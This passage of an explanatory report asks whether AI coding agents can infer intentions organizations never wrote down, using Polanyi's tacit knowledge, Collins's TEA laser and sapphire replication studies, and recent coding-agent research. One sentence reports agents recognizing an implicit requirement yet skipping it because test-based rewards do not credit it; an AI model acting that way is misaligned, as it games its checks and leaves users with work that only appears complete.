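# Can AI agents recover intentions that organizations never wrote down?

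## What organizations leave unwritten and how it could be recovered

People who give instructions at work state only part of what they expect. They assume that whoever takes the job knows the house rules, remembers what went wrong last year and can guess what the job is for. This is usually true of colleagues, but in software much of the work now goes to coding agents, which are AI systems that read and edit code, run commands and tests, and submit changes with little or no step-by-step direction. Whether these agents can work out what an organization expected but never wrote down is partly a question about AI, but it is also an older question that philosophers and sociologists of science studied in laboratories decades before coding agents existed.

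"I added a course_name field on the backend; update the frontend accordingly," one developer wrote to an AI assistant. The server side of the program now stored a course name, and the screens needed matching changes. Tang, Xu and colleagues (2026) quote this message in *Programming by Chat*, which draws on 74,998 messages that 899 developers sent to assistants during routine work.

The developer did not say which screens should show the name, whether users may edit it, or what to display for older courses that have none. An assistant would also have to guess whether the frontend has its own naming style, whether the change needs new tests, and whether a mobile app or a monthly export reads the same data and will break. *AM-Bench* (2026), a study of agents given incomplete tasks, advises users to specify other details that requests tend to omit: which data the agent may open, which operations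 it may perform, which changes need approval, and whether the user wants a diagnosis, a proposed change or a change already applied. The developer also gave no reason for adding the field.

Most such gaps do no harm. According to *TestJack* (2026), a method for auditing coding benchmarks, an omission is harmless when writer and reader share the background. When they do not, the result can run without errors and still be wrong. Tang and colleagues classified 7.21% of the messages as cases where the developer redirects an assistant whose output works but misses what the developer meant. Requests to adjust code already under way outnumbered requests for something new by about four to one, so these developers mostly specified what they wanted as they went along. A language model labelled the messages, in fair but imperfect agreement with human annotators. Two thirds of the projects had a single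 contributor, so the figures mostly describe people who had no colleagues' expectations to pass on.

A specification states explicitly what a piece of work must do, whether in a request, a document or a set of tests. Organizations also have unwritten constraints, which are limits that members expect everyone to respect although no document states them. *Hivemind* (2026), a proposal for using AI to share knowledge inside organizations, lists the reasons behind design decisions, past failures, team conventions and rules of thumb as knowledge that typically stays unwritten. The explanations it collects include that people are too busy to articulate what they know, that technical or remote workplaces offer few of the casual conversations in which such knowledge used to come up, and that some employees deliberately hide what they know from colleagues.

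### Knowing more than one can tell

*Hivemind* classes all of this as tacit knowledge and traces the idea to Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, who wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell." Polanyi meant knowledge that people use without being able to explain it, which is different from a design decision that nobody documented. *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) begins with cycling. A cyclist keeps her balance without being able to say how, even if her theory of it is entirely wrong. Polanyi explains this by distinguishing things we know by attending to them from things we know only by relying on them while we attend to something else. The cyclist relies on many small muscular movements while she attends to the ride, and if she fixes her attention on the movements, she can no longer ride properly. Medical diagnosis works the same way. Textbooks list the symptoms, but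 students learn to recognize them at the bedside, by practicing under a teacher.

Polanyi left open that such knowledge could later be put into words. Motion studies can identify some of the cyclist's movements afterwards, but his point is that she knew how to make them before anyone could describe them. He also argued that however carefully a teacher defines a term or points to an example, the pupil still has to work out what the teacher means, and a pupil who succeeds has discovered something the teacher could not tell. If he is right, even a very long specification depends on a reader who can supply what it leaves out.

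*Correctness, confidence, and context* (Shaw, 2026), a keynote on software assurance, describes a chemical company that moved its monitoring into a central control room and found that it had less control over the plant than it expected. Its experienced operators had been anticipating trouble from a new smell or a changed sound as they walked around the plant, and they no longer made those rounds once they worked in the control room.

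The sociologist Harry Collins made Polanyi's idea something one can look for in particular cases. Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, defines tacit knowledge as knowledge or abilities that scientists can pass on through personal contact but have not set out, or cannot set out, in formulas, diagrams, or verbal descriptions and instructions. The definition deliberately includes knowledge that could be written down but hasn't been. Collins distinguishes five kinds. His own examples come from the laboratory, mainly from a measurement on sapphire crystals. This report discusses that measurement and his later threefold scheme below. The table illustrates the five kinds with examples from a software office.

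| Kind of knowledge | Why it does not reach the learner on paper | An office example |
|---|---|---|
| Concealed | The expert keeps a trick of the trade back, or the publication has no room for it | The one engineer who can rescue a failed release never documents how |
| Mismatched salience | The expert does not realize what the learner needs to hear, and the learner does not know what to ask | Nobody tells a new hire that invoices depend on a nightly job, and she has never heard of the job |
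| Ostensive | Words and pictures cannot convey what pointing, demonstrating or feeling can | A designer cannot define "too cluttered" but can point to it on a screen |
| Unrecognized | The expert does something in a certain way without realizing that it is important | A team always restarts two services in the same order, unaware that the order prevents data loss |
| Uncognized or uncognizable | People exercise the ability without knowing how, as they do when they speak their native language | A developer can tell that a reviewer's "maybe reconsider this" means no |

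Unrecognized knowledge can last a very long time. Collins (2000), in the working-paper version of the same article, mentions the varnish that Stradivarius used and passed on to his apprentices. Researchers had only just recognized the varnish's importance when Collins wrote.

How unwritten knowledge can be recovered depends on why nobody wrote it down. If people didn't bother to record something, or preferred not to, time or an incentive may be enough. Mismatched salience is almost as easy to fix, since the expert could answer in a sentence if anyone thought to ask. Goodwill doesn't help with unrecognized knowledge, because nobody knows there is anything to report. Collins expects much of it to become explicit only as people come to understand the work better. Opinions differ on uncognizable knowledge, such as the ability to speak a language. Some expect science to explain such abilities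 in terms of the body and brain, while others hold that they are irreducibly social. Collins sets the dispute aside because, either way, people won't be able to spell these abilities out for the foreseeable future.

Shaw's distinction is more practical for readers. She calls context implicit if a reader could in principle infer it from other information, and tacit if it is undocumented and often not consciously articulated. But a newcomer who is missing context cannot easily tell which kind it is.

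### Know-how, convention and intention

People also confuse three things that may be missing. The first is how to do the task. The second is a convention, a shared way of doing something that others rely on, even though it could have been done differently. The third is the intention, which is what the person or organization giving the instruction wanted, including the reasons someone would use to decide cases the instruction does not cover.

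Conventions can arise without anyone choosing them. Shaw relays the experience of an architect named Binns, whose software measures wafers in semiconductor manufacturing. His component collected data only for internal use. When the process changed, he changed the data, and other teams complained because they had come to depend on it, even though he had never published it. Even fixing a bug could cause trouble if those teams had discovered it and were compensating for it. Binns knew his own component and what he wanted from it, but he didn't know what others relied on.

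To illustrate intention, Shaw retells a forty-year-old example about a computer that controlled a chemical reactor. One requirement was "If a fault occurs, leave all controlled variables as they were." The system engineers meant the temperature and pressure of the process. The programmers took "controlled variables" to mean values in the software, such as the setting of the valve that admitted the catalyst. When a fault occurred just after the program had opened that valve, the program left it open and the reactor overheated. The programmers had competently followed the requirement as written, but if they had known why it existed, they would have seen that it could not mean holding the valve open.

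So someone can reproduce a working system without knowing what it was for. Shaw reports that several papers at a 2026 software architecture conference used AI to analyze existing code. The AI largely succeeded in recovering the modules and the dependencies between them, but largely failed to recover the abstractions that had led to that structure. Similarly, an agent might add the course_name field to every form in the correct style and pass all the tests. But if the developer had introduced the field so that auditors could see a course's original title, letting users edit it would defeat that purpose, and the existing screens might contain no hint of this.

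### What a coding agent can see and do

*How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) defined a coding agent, for the developers it surveyed, as one that can "read and modify a codebase across multiple steps on its own." Older programming assistants completed a line or wrote a function on request. In *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents*, Valente (2026) built a deliberately small agent, called Ark, to show how they work. The program sends a language model its standing instructions, the task, and a record of the run so far. The model then requests one action: list the files, read a file, search for text, or run the tests. The program carries out the action, adds the output to the record, and sends everything again until the model returns a patch, which is a list of proposed edits. The loop takes 18 lines of code, and with a small commercial model Ark solved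 eight of ten maintenance tasks.

An agent of this kind works from the repository, meaning the project's stored files and their change history, plus whatever people type. It therefore lacks anything the team decided in a meeting and never wrote down. The language model retains nothing between calls, and Ark starts each run with an empty record, so it cannot remember mistakes from earlier runs either. Developers write guidance files to fill these gaps. Anthropic, which makes the agent Claude Code, recommends a file of commands, code style and workflow rules that the agent reads at the start of every conversation, to give it context it cannot infer. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) offers an early classification of what such files contain, with no separate category for the reasons behind the rules: rules and conventions, general knowledge about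 the repository, task descriptions and plans, and problem-solving tactics.

Agents already do enough work for the gap to have practical consequences. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) cites a count of more than 456,000 pull requests that five agents opened in six months. Pull requests are proposed changes that a project's maintainers review and then merge or reject. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a team at OpenAI that spent five months building and shipping a test version of a product without writing any code by hand. Programmers on an ordinary team follow its conventions out of habit, often without thinking about it. When agents write the code, those conventions have to reach them some other way.

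### Four routes of recovery

An agent, or a person in the same position, can read traces, meaning anything readable that past work leaves behind, such as code, tests, edit history, review comments or notebooks. Traces may contain more than their makers could have explained. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) gave a language model 320 tutoring conversations in which a child had made a math mistake, each with a novice's reply and an expert's, and the model wrote guidance from them. Other researchers had already interviewed four expert tutors and distilled their reasoning into a three-step framework. On a ten-point scale, novices given the model's guidance came about half a point closer to the experts' standard than novices given the framework.

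This is direct but limited evidence that behavior can reveal what interviews miss. A language model scored the replies, and the advantage was in how caring they were, with no clear difference in usefulness. Guidance that the model wrote without seeing any conversations did about as well as the experts' framework. The experiment also concerned how to do a task, so it doesn't show whether traces reveal intentions.

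Agents can miss information even when it is in the material they read. *Legacy System Modernization with Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that moved old software to a new system. The agent carried over the rules written as explicit validations but missed others contained in optional parameters and query filters, including one that blocked users from deleting certain default codes.

The obvious way to fill gaps in the record is to ask people. In *OSFoundry* (2026), a system for building operating systems with agents, one agent first reads the relevant code for unstated agreements between components and for missing or conflicting information, then questions the developer. It rereads the code after each answer, until the two interpret the job the same way. Collins's account suggests that such questioning could help. Members of a group cannot describe what they take for granted, but a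 stranger can come to notice it, as an anthropologist might, and an agent is always something of a stranger. Mismatched salience could still make questioning fail, since an agent won't ask about a gap it doesn't suspect. *PRAXIS* (2026), discussed in a later section, reports agents with this problem.

When an agent learns by practicing with feedback, people don't have to state the rule as long as they can recognize good and bad results. *AutoOnboarder* (2026) copies the way a company walks a new employee through a few representative cases. One agent repeatedly adjusts another's setup using only tens of examples, and the designers keep the real evaluation cases on a separate machine. What the agent learns this way depends on what the feedback covers. *TestJack* notes that agents may recognize an implicit requirement and skip it anyway, because test-based rewards give no credit for behavior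 the tests don't cover.

People can also pick up unwritten knowledge by working beside those who have it. Collins observes that an experimenter who cannot get an apparatus to work will often succeed after spending time in the laboratory of someone who can, and all five of his kinds of knowledge can be passed on this way. Whether software can learn this way is disputed. *Knowledge Activation* (2026) argues that autonomous agents cannot access knowledge that depends on social participation, and that organizations should encode it for them instead. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026) adapts practices from apprenticeship to developers and AI, such as teaching standards through examples in context and thinking aloud before committing to a solution. This probably does not amount to working side by side in Collins's sense, because the agent receives only what the developer puts into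 the conversation. When a run ended, an agent built like Ark would also lose whatever it had learned, unless someone had written it down.

Each of these routes gives the agent a guess about what people expected, and somebody has to check whether the guess is right. When a physicist copies a laser, whether it fires is an independent check, one that does not depend on the judgment being tested. The developer with the course_name field has a test suite that may pass even when the name is on the wrong screen. People who hand work to agents therefore need to know how much they must put into the specification and how much they can leave to intent inference, the agent's attempt to work out what they want from their words, their behavior and the state in which they left things. Oversight, the means by which people check an agent's work and correct or stop it, has a similar problem, because the people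 checking may be unable to say what they are checking for.

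## The TEA laser: copying a device from published papers

In 1971 Collins, a master's student looking for a dissertation topic, found physicists in several British laboratories trying to build a new kind of laser, the TEA laser. Other physicists had already built one and published articles about it, so he set out to study how the newcomers learned to build theirs. In *The TEA Set* (1974), Collins reported that nobody he had spoken to had built one from written sources alone.

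### An even discharge in dense gas

The device was the transversely excited atmospheric pressure carbon dioxide laser, or TEA laser. In a gas laser, an electric current gives energy to gas molecules, which release it as light. Mirrors send the light back and forth through the gas until it builds into a beam. Denser gas can give a more powerful beam, so in the late 1960s many laboratories were trying to raise the gas pressure.

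A gas laser is hard to run at high pressure because a current spreads evenly only through thin gas. Above a few thousandths of an atmosphere, the current usually collapses into an arc, a narrow spark, and most of the gas gets no energy. In early 1970, a Canadian defense laboratory, which Collins calls Origin, announced that it had a laser working at full atmospheric pressure. Nobody else had got much beyond half an atmosphere.

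Origin's physicists sent the current in pulses too short for an arc to form. They also ran it across the laser instead of along its length, which shortened the gap it had to cross and kept the voltage manageable. A later version, the double-discharge laser, used a small preliminary discharge to prepare the gas for the main pulse. The equipment cost only £500 to £2,000, and anyone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days.

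### What Collins found

In the summer of 1971 Collins located seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to. He found them by asking each one for the names of others. To check that he had missed nobody, he sent a questionnaire to every physics department in the country, looked through research grant applications, and searched for papers that cited the original articles. These methods turned up only laboratories he already knew about. He interviewed the builders and toured their laboratories, and later did the same at the five North American laboratories through which the technique had reached Britain.

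About thirteen papers citing the first article came out every quarter, so the builders had plenty to read. Several people tried to work from articles, preprints and internal reports, but all of them failed. The builders mainly used the literature to find out who had done what. Apart from Origin, the laboratories with working lasers had learned from a laboratory that already had one, through visits, telephone calls or a change of staff. Collins's diagram of these transfers has twelve links, four of which involved somebody moving to another laboratory for a long stay.

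Attempts to build the laser often failed even after a visit, and these failures led to more visits and calls. One British group outside the sample built what its members believed was an exact copy of a working laser. The copy did not work, and they gave up when they could not find out why.

Collins later told the story more neatly in an interview, *Cracking the Crystal in STS* (Fetz and Collins, 2018). He recalls "a very clean result" in which people whose lasers worked had spent time with others whose lasers worked, and people whose lasers didn't work had not. The 1974 paper supports the first claim better than the second. Collins also recalls thinking of the builders as people learning a language or a way of life, and introducing the term "tacit knowledge" only after a referee suggested it.

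The person giving advice also had to have built a laser. Two physicists told Collins that they had tried and failed to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never made one. In *Changing Order*, his 1985 book on replication, Collins presented this requirement as a general finding, and wrote that even a learner with an open and experienced informant was unlikely to succeed without a long period of contact. Two failures are weak evidence for a general rule. But if the rule holds, it is a problem for coding agents, because an agent that has read everything written about a job is in much the same position as the person who had all the particulars.

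### The short lead and the banister rail

Two details show what the articles failed to convey. The first concerns a capacitor, which stored electric charge and released it into the gas. In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), Collins explains that the capacitor was big and heavy, so anyone working from a circuit diagram naturally stood it on the bench and ran a lead up to the top electrode. That lead was too long, because the laser needed a very sudden pulse and a longer wire has more inductance, so it resists sudden changes in current more strongly. People who had visited a laboratory with a working laser built a complicated metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode.

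The circuit diagram was correct. Circuit diagrams show which parts connect and, by convention, leave out the distances between them, so a reader could follow one exactly and build something that looked like a laser but produced no beam.

Many of those who got the lead right did not understand it either. Collins wrote in 2010 that scientists copied short leads from existing designs "without knowing why." Thornton (2013), in *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, objects that if nobody knew the lead mattered, it is hard to see how this was knowledge. Perhaps people just copied the short lead along with everything else.

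That is a fair objection to the word "knowledge," but the short lead would have mattered just as much to a newcomer under any name. Interviews would not have helped the newcomer find it while nobody knew it mattered, but measuring a working laser would have given the right length, along with many irrelevant measurements. A coding agent that closely copies existing code may likewise preserve a precaution that nobody remembers taking, but it may remove that precaution when asked to tidy up.

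Experience sometimes let people spot such things. A spokesman at Origin told Collins about another laboratory's laser that worked because of the inductance of its transformer, a part that people then thought insignificant. He said he had seen this only because of his previous experience.

The second detail concerns the electrodes, the pieces of metal that pass current through the gas. One laboratory with a working double-discharge laser passed on the equations for their curved surfaces, known as Rogowski profiles, and gave the impression that the machining had to be very precise. A laboratory that tried to machine them that precisely found it impossible. Meanwhile, another British laboratory shaped its electrodes roughly with templates and a file, and an American one used lengths of aluminum banister rail. Both were completely successful. Collins estimated that if the British laboratories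 had talked to each other, one of them could have saved about six months and £2,000.

So the unwritten knowledge includes what people can safely ignore. This is hard to recover from a finished product, because a laser with finely machined electrodes contains no sign that rough ones would have worked. A newcomer has to find somebody who did it differently or try a cruder version. Similarly, if every function in an old program checks its input in three ways, an agent cannot tell from the code alone whether all three checks are necessary or the original programmer was just cautious.

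### Secrecy or ignorance?

A skeptic could say that the articles failed because their authors left things out on purpose, and Collins's own paper contains a good deal of evidence for this. A member of Origin told him that people publish enough to prove they have done it but "never enough to enable anyone else to do it." Another physicist complained about "pseudo publications," which look complete but deliberately omit something.

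Visits had similar limits. No one reported an outright refusal, but some hosts showed visitors only part of the apparatus. Others withheld information by answering every question but volunteering nothing, which worked because the visitors often did not know what to ask.

Competition explains much of this. The British universities worried that larger laboratories would take their ideas and get ahead, so they shared little with one another. When Collins told them who else was working on the same laser, they made no new contacts. Most of them got their help from a government defense laboratory he calls Grimbledon, which was so far ahead that it had little to lose by sharing.

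But some of the missing information was unknown to everyone. A physicist who had helped develop the double-discharge laser described adding a row of wires for one reason and finding that they improved the discharge for another. He had four conflicting theories of how these lasers worked. Even a visitor who examined a laser closely, with a host who had nothing to hide, could miss something crucial because the host did not know it mattered.

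The clearest evidence against secrecy as a full explanation is Collins's account, in *Changing Order*, of a builder named Harrison who tried to make two TEA lasers. *Notes to Experiment in Physics*, by Allan Franklin and Slobodan Perović in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, summarizes the case. Harrison had worked with such lasers before and had excellent contacts among the experts, so it is hard to blame his great difficulty on colleagues who wouldn't talk to him. He eventually found errors in his apparatus, corrected them, and got both lasers to work.

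Collins did not try to measure how much of the difficulty came from secrecy and how much from ignorance, and the learner often could not have told them apart. In *At the margins of tacit knowledge*, Lynch (2013) argues that secrets deserve more attention than Collins gives them because they show how ambiguous the line between tacit and explicit knowledge can be.

### Could a better article have been enough?

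The early articles were a poor test of what writing can convey. Collins thought their authors wanted to claim priority and little else. He also mentions an unusually detailed later article in the *Review of Scientific Instruments*, with scale drawings, photographs, coordinates for the electrodes, instructions for making the machining tool, and lists of manufacturers' part numbers. An American university laboratory that set out to build a laser from it first telephoned the authors to ask whether the tolerances were really correct. After the call, its members decided to have the electrodes made from graphite instead of aluminum and to contract out the work.

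Collins published before anyone knew how this attempt would end. The phone call suggests that even readers of a very full specification could not tell how seriously to take its numbers, which is the banister-rail problem again. But a phone call is much less contact than a long stay in a laboratory, so the study leaves open how much a patient author with no reason to hide anything could have conveyed.

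Collins's descriptions of the literature have also changed. In 1974 he wrote that the publications seemed to have had no significant information content. In the Physics Today interview he said that the journals contained "very good information" about how to build the laser. The earlier description is closer to the interviews he conducted, and it makes the result less striking. If the articles were bad, their readers' failure to build the laser is weak evidence of the limits of good articles.

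He also conceded that, although laboratories usually learned through contact with experts, one might someday succeed with published sources alone, since it could always reinvent the device by trial and error. Origin's physicists had built theirs with no one to visit, and despite written and verbal assurances that the principle could not work. Grimbledon and a French laboratory were at most six months behind Origin in building a double-discharge laser.

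A third option was to buy the laser. By 1974 two Canadian firms were making it under license, and one had sold a laser to a British laboratory that had tried and failed to build its own. Under the license, Origin and another North American laboratory had given the firms continuing consultancy as well as engineers' drawings.

### The beam as an independent check

Trial and error is practical only if people can recognize success, and with this laser they could, because the beam was strong enough to make the laboratory wall smoke. This check was independent of anyone's views about inductance or electrodes, so a builder, a rival and a visiting sociologist would all have agreed about whether the laser worked. In *Changing Order*, Collins called this a "universally agreed criterion of experimental quality."

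The check was also hard to pass by accident. Collins contrasts building a laser with detecting telepathy. In a telepathy experiment, ordinary sights and sounds can leak to the subject and produce a false positive, while mistakes in building a laser tend to leave the builder with no beam. Software tests give less protection, because a program can pass a test that never tries the case that matters.

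Even so, when a laser produced no beam, its builders knew that something was wrong but not what it was, so a group could end up with an apparently exact copy and no idea how to fix it. Builders who did get a beam still couldn't tell which features were necessary, so they could go on machining electrodes more carefully than they needed to.

A working beam could also show that people had got what they wanted, but only because they wanted something simple. Three of the seven British laboratories needed a source of radiation for other experiments, so a working beam was nearly all they wanted. The developer who asked for a course_name field had no equivalent way to tell whether the request had been met.

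### When nobody agrees what success looks like

For his doctorate, Collins compared the laser with gravitational wave physics, a field in which scientists openly disagreed. Gravitational waves are ripples in space and time that Einstein's general theory of relativity predicts. Joseph Weber, a physicist at the University of Maryland, had built detectors from large metal bars that should vibrate when a wave passed, and he claimed to have recorded waves. Other physicists built detectors to test the claim, and Collins visited them too. *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics* (Collins, 2016) reports that he conducted eight interviews in 1972 and fourteen more later.

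While driving across Nevada at the end of his 1972 trip, he realized that the comparison would not work. With the lasers, he could see who had acquired the skill. With the detectors, he could not tell which ones were working, because the physicists disagreed about what a working detector should do. He was dismayed for about twenty minutes, and then decided that the scientists' own difficulty was the more interesting subject. He named it the experimenters' regress. It goes as follows:

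1. To find out whether waves of the strength Weber reported exist, physicists need a good detector.
2. Building one takes skill, and a detector that someone has built badly may record nothing, or record something else. Physicists therefore have to judge whether a given detector is good.
3. They normally judge apparatus by its results. A good laser produces a beam, and a good detector should record whatever is there.
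4. But whether there is anything to record is the question they started with, so they are back at the first step.

Someone who built a detector and saw nothing could conclude that there were no waves or that the detector was poor. Weber had reason to suspect the detector. In a 1975 interview, published by Collins through Cardiff University, he said he could not recall a complex experiment that worked well when he first turned it on. He also said that confirming his results would take somebody dedicated enough to keep going until the apparatus worked. That was reasonable advice for someone copying a laser, but in this dispute it also meant that Weber could attribute any negative result to a poor detector.

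Franklin has argued for decades that physicists have ways out of this circle. The most important is calibration, which means testing an instrument on something they already understand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998) gives the example of a new spectrometer, an instrument that separates light by wavelength. If it reproduces the known pattern of light from hydrogen, physicists have more reason to trust what it records from an unfamiliar substance. Physicists could similarly send electrical pulses of known strength into a gravitational-wave detector and check whether it registers them.

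In notes on his research published by Cardiff University, Collins replies that a pulse is a stand-in for a gravitational wave, and that Weber could have refused to accept that the two affect the detector in the same way. Franklin and Perović answer that in most experiments there is no serious doubt about the stand-in, and that Collins chose an atypical case. They add that the laser does not support the regress, since everyone could see when Harrison had succeeded. Collins agrees on that last point, having written that the laser's builders broke the circle easily.

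The two sides also explain the end of the dispute differently. Franklin argues in *Gravity Waves and Neutrinos* that the critics won because their results were far more credible than Weber's, and that by 1975 physicists had agreed that his claim was unsubstantiated. One problem Franklin mentions is that Weber had claimed to find matching signals in data that were actually recorded four hours apart. Collins, in his summary for Cardiff University, says that the negative results were ambivalent and that the dispute ended for most physicists after Richard Garwin published a forthright rejection and others followed. Collins denies that he ever called the critics irrational or replication impossible.

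These accounts are closer than they first appear. Both describe physicists arguing about the quality of particular experiments, and neither treats the number of failed replications as decisive. Franklin is more persuasive about calibration in general, because a stand-in can provide good evidence even if a determined opponent could reject it. But Collins is right that the stand-in's value depends on a judgment about how closely it resembles the real thing.

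Software teams have to make the same judgment about tests, which stand in for the demands users will eventually make. If a coding agent writes both a program and its tests, and a test fails, either one may be wrong. The team can tell which only if it has some other way of knowing what the program was supposed to do.

An agreed sign of success can also appear later. Physicists accepted the first detection of gravitational waves, made in 2015, after decades of work with far more sensitive instruments. Collins (2016), in *Gravitational waves and scientific realism*, expects that physicists will be able to judge by the results whether later experiments were done competently, as the builders of TEA lasers could from the start.

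## The sapphire measurement: learning by working beside experts

The laser interferometers that recorded gravitational waves in 2015 bounce light off hanging mirrors to measure tiny changes in distance. In the 1990s their designers wanted a better mirror material. A group at Moscow State University had been reporting for about twenty years that sapphire was remarkably good, but nobody elsewhere could reproduce its results. Collins followed the attempts to repeat the Russian measurement and was observing experiments at Glasgow University in the summer of 1999, when a Western group first succeeded.

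### What Q measures

The Russians had measured sapphire's quality factor, or Q, which describes how slowly a vibrating object loses energy. A bell that rings for a long time has a high Q. Q is 2π times the energy stored in a vibration, divided by the energy lost in one cycle, so an object with a Q of 400 million (4 × 10⁸) loses about one part in 64 million of its energy per cycle. It also vibrates within a very narrow band of frequencies. The designers wanted this because the vibrations of a mirror with a lower Q could spread into the frequencies at which they hoped to find gravitational waves.

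A vibration falls to half its original size after a time of Q × ln 2 / (π × frequency). The crystals in these experiments vibrated about 40,000 times a second, so a Q of 400 million means about 37 minutes and a Q of 50 million means less than five. (Collins's article mentions ringing that lasts tens of years, but this cannot be right for such crystals.)

To measure Q, physicists loop a thread or wire around the middle of a sapphire cylinder and clamp both ends above it, so that the crystal hangs like a pendulum. They pump out the air, set the crystal vibrating with an electric field, switch the field off, and use a laser to record how quickly the vibration dies away. The crystal also loses energy to everything that touches it. The thread can pick up the vibration, rub against the crystal or slip in the clamp, and any remaining air damps the vibration.

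All these losses lower the measured Q, and very little can raise it by accident. A low reading could therefore mean either a bad crystal or a bad suspension, but a high reading was strong evidence of a good crystal.

### A year of visits

Vladimir Braginsky's group in Moscow had reported Qs of up to 400 million in sapphire at room temperature. Physicists at Caltech, Stanford, Perth and Glasgow tried to match these figures, but until the summer of 1999 nobody outside Moscow had measured more than about 50 million. Some Western physicists doubted the Russian results. They had few ties with Russian laboratories, and Braginsky had once disagreed publicly with Robert Dicke, a famous American experimentalist, over another result. The Russians had first studied sapphire for missile guidance, and they let people think their crystals might be special. But the Caltech theorist Kip Thorne had backed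 Braginsky for two decades, and such a high Q broke no known law of physics.

In the summer of 1998, members of the Glasgow group spent a week in Moscow. Soon afterwards a Moscow physicist, whom Collins calls Checkhov, spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high Q. Checkhov left behind a piece of sapphire that was supposed to reach a Q of 100 million. The Glasgow physicists spent three weeks trying 20 different suspensions on it but never got much above 20 million. When they e-mailed him, he checked the Moscow notebooks and found that the crystal was not as good as he had said.

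Checkhov returned in the summer of 1999 with another crystal. He and the Glasgow group worked 90 hours in a week, and in mid-June they measured a Q of more than 100 million. They got a similar result with sapphire grown in the United States, so the Russians' success could not have depended on special crystals. A member of the Glasgow group then repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present.

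The Stanford result is good evidence that Glasgow had acquired the skill. It is harder to say how much of the earlier failure came from lacking it, because the better crystal and the extra week of coaching came at the same time. Collins claims only that missing tacit knowledge caused at least some of the delay. It was also possible to succeed without visits. In July 1999 an Australian group briefly reported that it had repeated the Russian result independently, with a tungsten wire.

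### What Glasgow learned

The table lists the main changes in how the Glasgow group worked and where Collins places them among his five kinds of tacit knowledge.

| Part of the work | Glasgow's earlier practice | Checkhov's practice | Collins's kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspension length | Similar to a full-scale detector | As short as possible | Concealed or mismatched salience |
| Vacuum | Pump for two and a half hours before every run | Pump for half as long, and save the best vacuum for the final measurement | Concealed or mismatched salience |
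| Clamping | No comparable routine of tiny adjustments | Adjust the clamp minutely, again and again | Ostensive |
| Thread | Steel piano wire | Fine Chinese silk for most runs | Mismatched salience, ostensive and unrecognized |
| Grease | Apiezon, a laboratory grease | Pork fat or grease from his own skin | Mismatched salience, ostensive and unrecognized |
| Patience | Accept a value after several runs agreed | Keep varying the setup for days before believing a value | None |

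The first two changes mainly saved time and effort. A rougher vacuum cut over an hour from each run. A short suspension has fewer natural frequencies close to the crystal's, so it was less likely to drain the vibration, and the group wasted fewer setups. These savings mattered because the physicists needed many attempts, but nobody would normally report the vacuum used in a trial run.

Some of the advice was already in print, in a book by Braginsky and two colleagues. The book had a diagram of a crystal on a very short suspension, but readers could easily take it as schematic, like the circuit diagram for the laser. The book also stated that a fatty film, such as pork fat, was important where the thread touched the crystal, but it didn't give an amount. With too much grease the crystal wobbled, and with too little the thread stuck and slipped. A Glasgow physicist whom Collins calls Ericson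 judged the amount by looking at the band of grease on the crystal, and said "there's a feel for what's enough and what's too much."

Checkhov had two ways of applying so little grease. He could rub lard into a thick Italian thread, wipe most of it off, hang the crystal in the thread to leave a faint track, then rehang it on fine silk along the same track. Or he could run the silk across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. The Glasgow group adopted the ear method and found that it worked only with some people's skin, so their notebooks included entries such as "Fred-greased Russian thread." Checkhov probably could not have warned them that the method depended on whose skin was used, unless he had already compared his with other people's.

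This sorting is approximate, because one piece of knowledge can fail to reach a learner for several reasons at once. Collins found nothing of his fifth kind, uncognizable knowledge, since both groups already shared what he calls the "language of science." The case therefore shows only how one group of physicists learned from another, and someone who knew no physics would have needed much more than two weeks with Checkhov.

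The leader of the Glasgow group, whom Collins calls Donald, said that most of all they had learned patience. They used to get the same Q several times in a morning and conclude that it was the crystal's Q. But if the clamp was absorbing energy, it could do so equally in every run, and the results would agree but all be wrong. A coding agent that runs the same inadequate test five times can be misled in a similar way.

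### Why trust came first

After a few days in Moscow, the Glasgow physicists were convinced that the Russian results were correct, although they had not seen a high Q. They stayed convinced through months of failure, even after learning that Checkhov had been wrong about his crystal. Collins remarks that people would treat a similar sequence of events as nearly disproving a paranormal effect.

Donald's explanation was partly about character, since he thought that after a week of working with someone "you either trust them or you don't." He also had evidence, because Checkhov would suggest small changes that improved the result and correctly warn that others would make it worse. The visitors could therefore check many of Checkhov's smaller claims, though not his main one.

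This trust affected how long they kept trying. A physicist who cannot repeat a result must decide whether to give up, run more experiments, arrange a visit or announce the failure. Another physicist told Collins that building a helium-neon laser took so much patience that nobody would believe it could work unless they already knew it did. Successful replication creates trust, but Collins argues that trust also makes replication possible by keeping people working through the failures.

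Trust could just as easily have kept the Glasgow team working on a mistake. Measuring a high Q eventually gave them good evidence that they weren't, because one was hard to produce by accident. Someone could easily have faked the result, for example by falsifying the time scale, but the later measurement at Stanford made fraud implausible too. Where the outcome is harder to check, a learner's confidence in an expert is much weaker evidence that the expert is right.

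Collins also proposed that scientists report in their papers how hard it was to get a result and how hard it still is, which he calls a second-order measure of skill. In his invented example, a group needs 17 months and about 165 runs to succeed the first time, and then usually about seven runs for each new sample, with a range of one to 13. Readers would learn from such a note that failing 20 times was normal, though not how to grease a thread. He concedes that under current conventions the note would look like an admission of weakness.

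The proposal would transfer easily to software, where the history of changes could record how many attempts a fix had needed. However, programmers often combine their attempts into one change before sharing it, so someone who later reads a two-line fix may not know that it took three weeks.

### Apprentices and access to the real work

Checkhov's week in Glasgow was a short, intense form of apprenticeship between experts. The anthropologist Jean Lave and her colleague Etienne Wenger studied longer, more ordinary forms in *Situated Learning* (1991). They argued that people learn a trade mainly by taking a growing part in its real work. A newcomer has an accepted place among the practitioners, starts with minor but useful tasks, and gradually takes on more important ones. Lave and Wenger call this legitimate peripheral participation.

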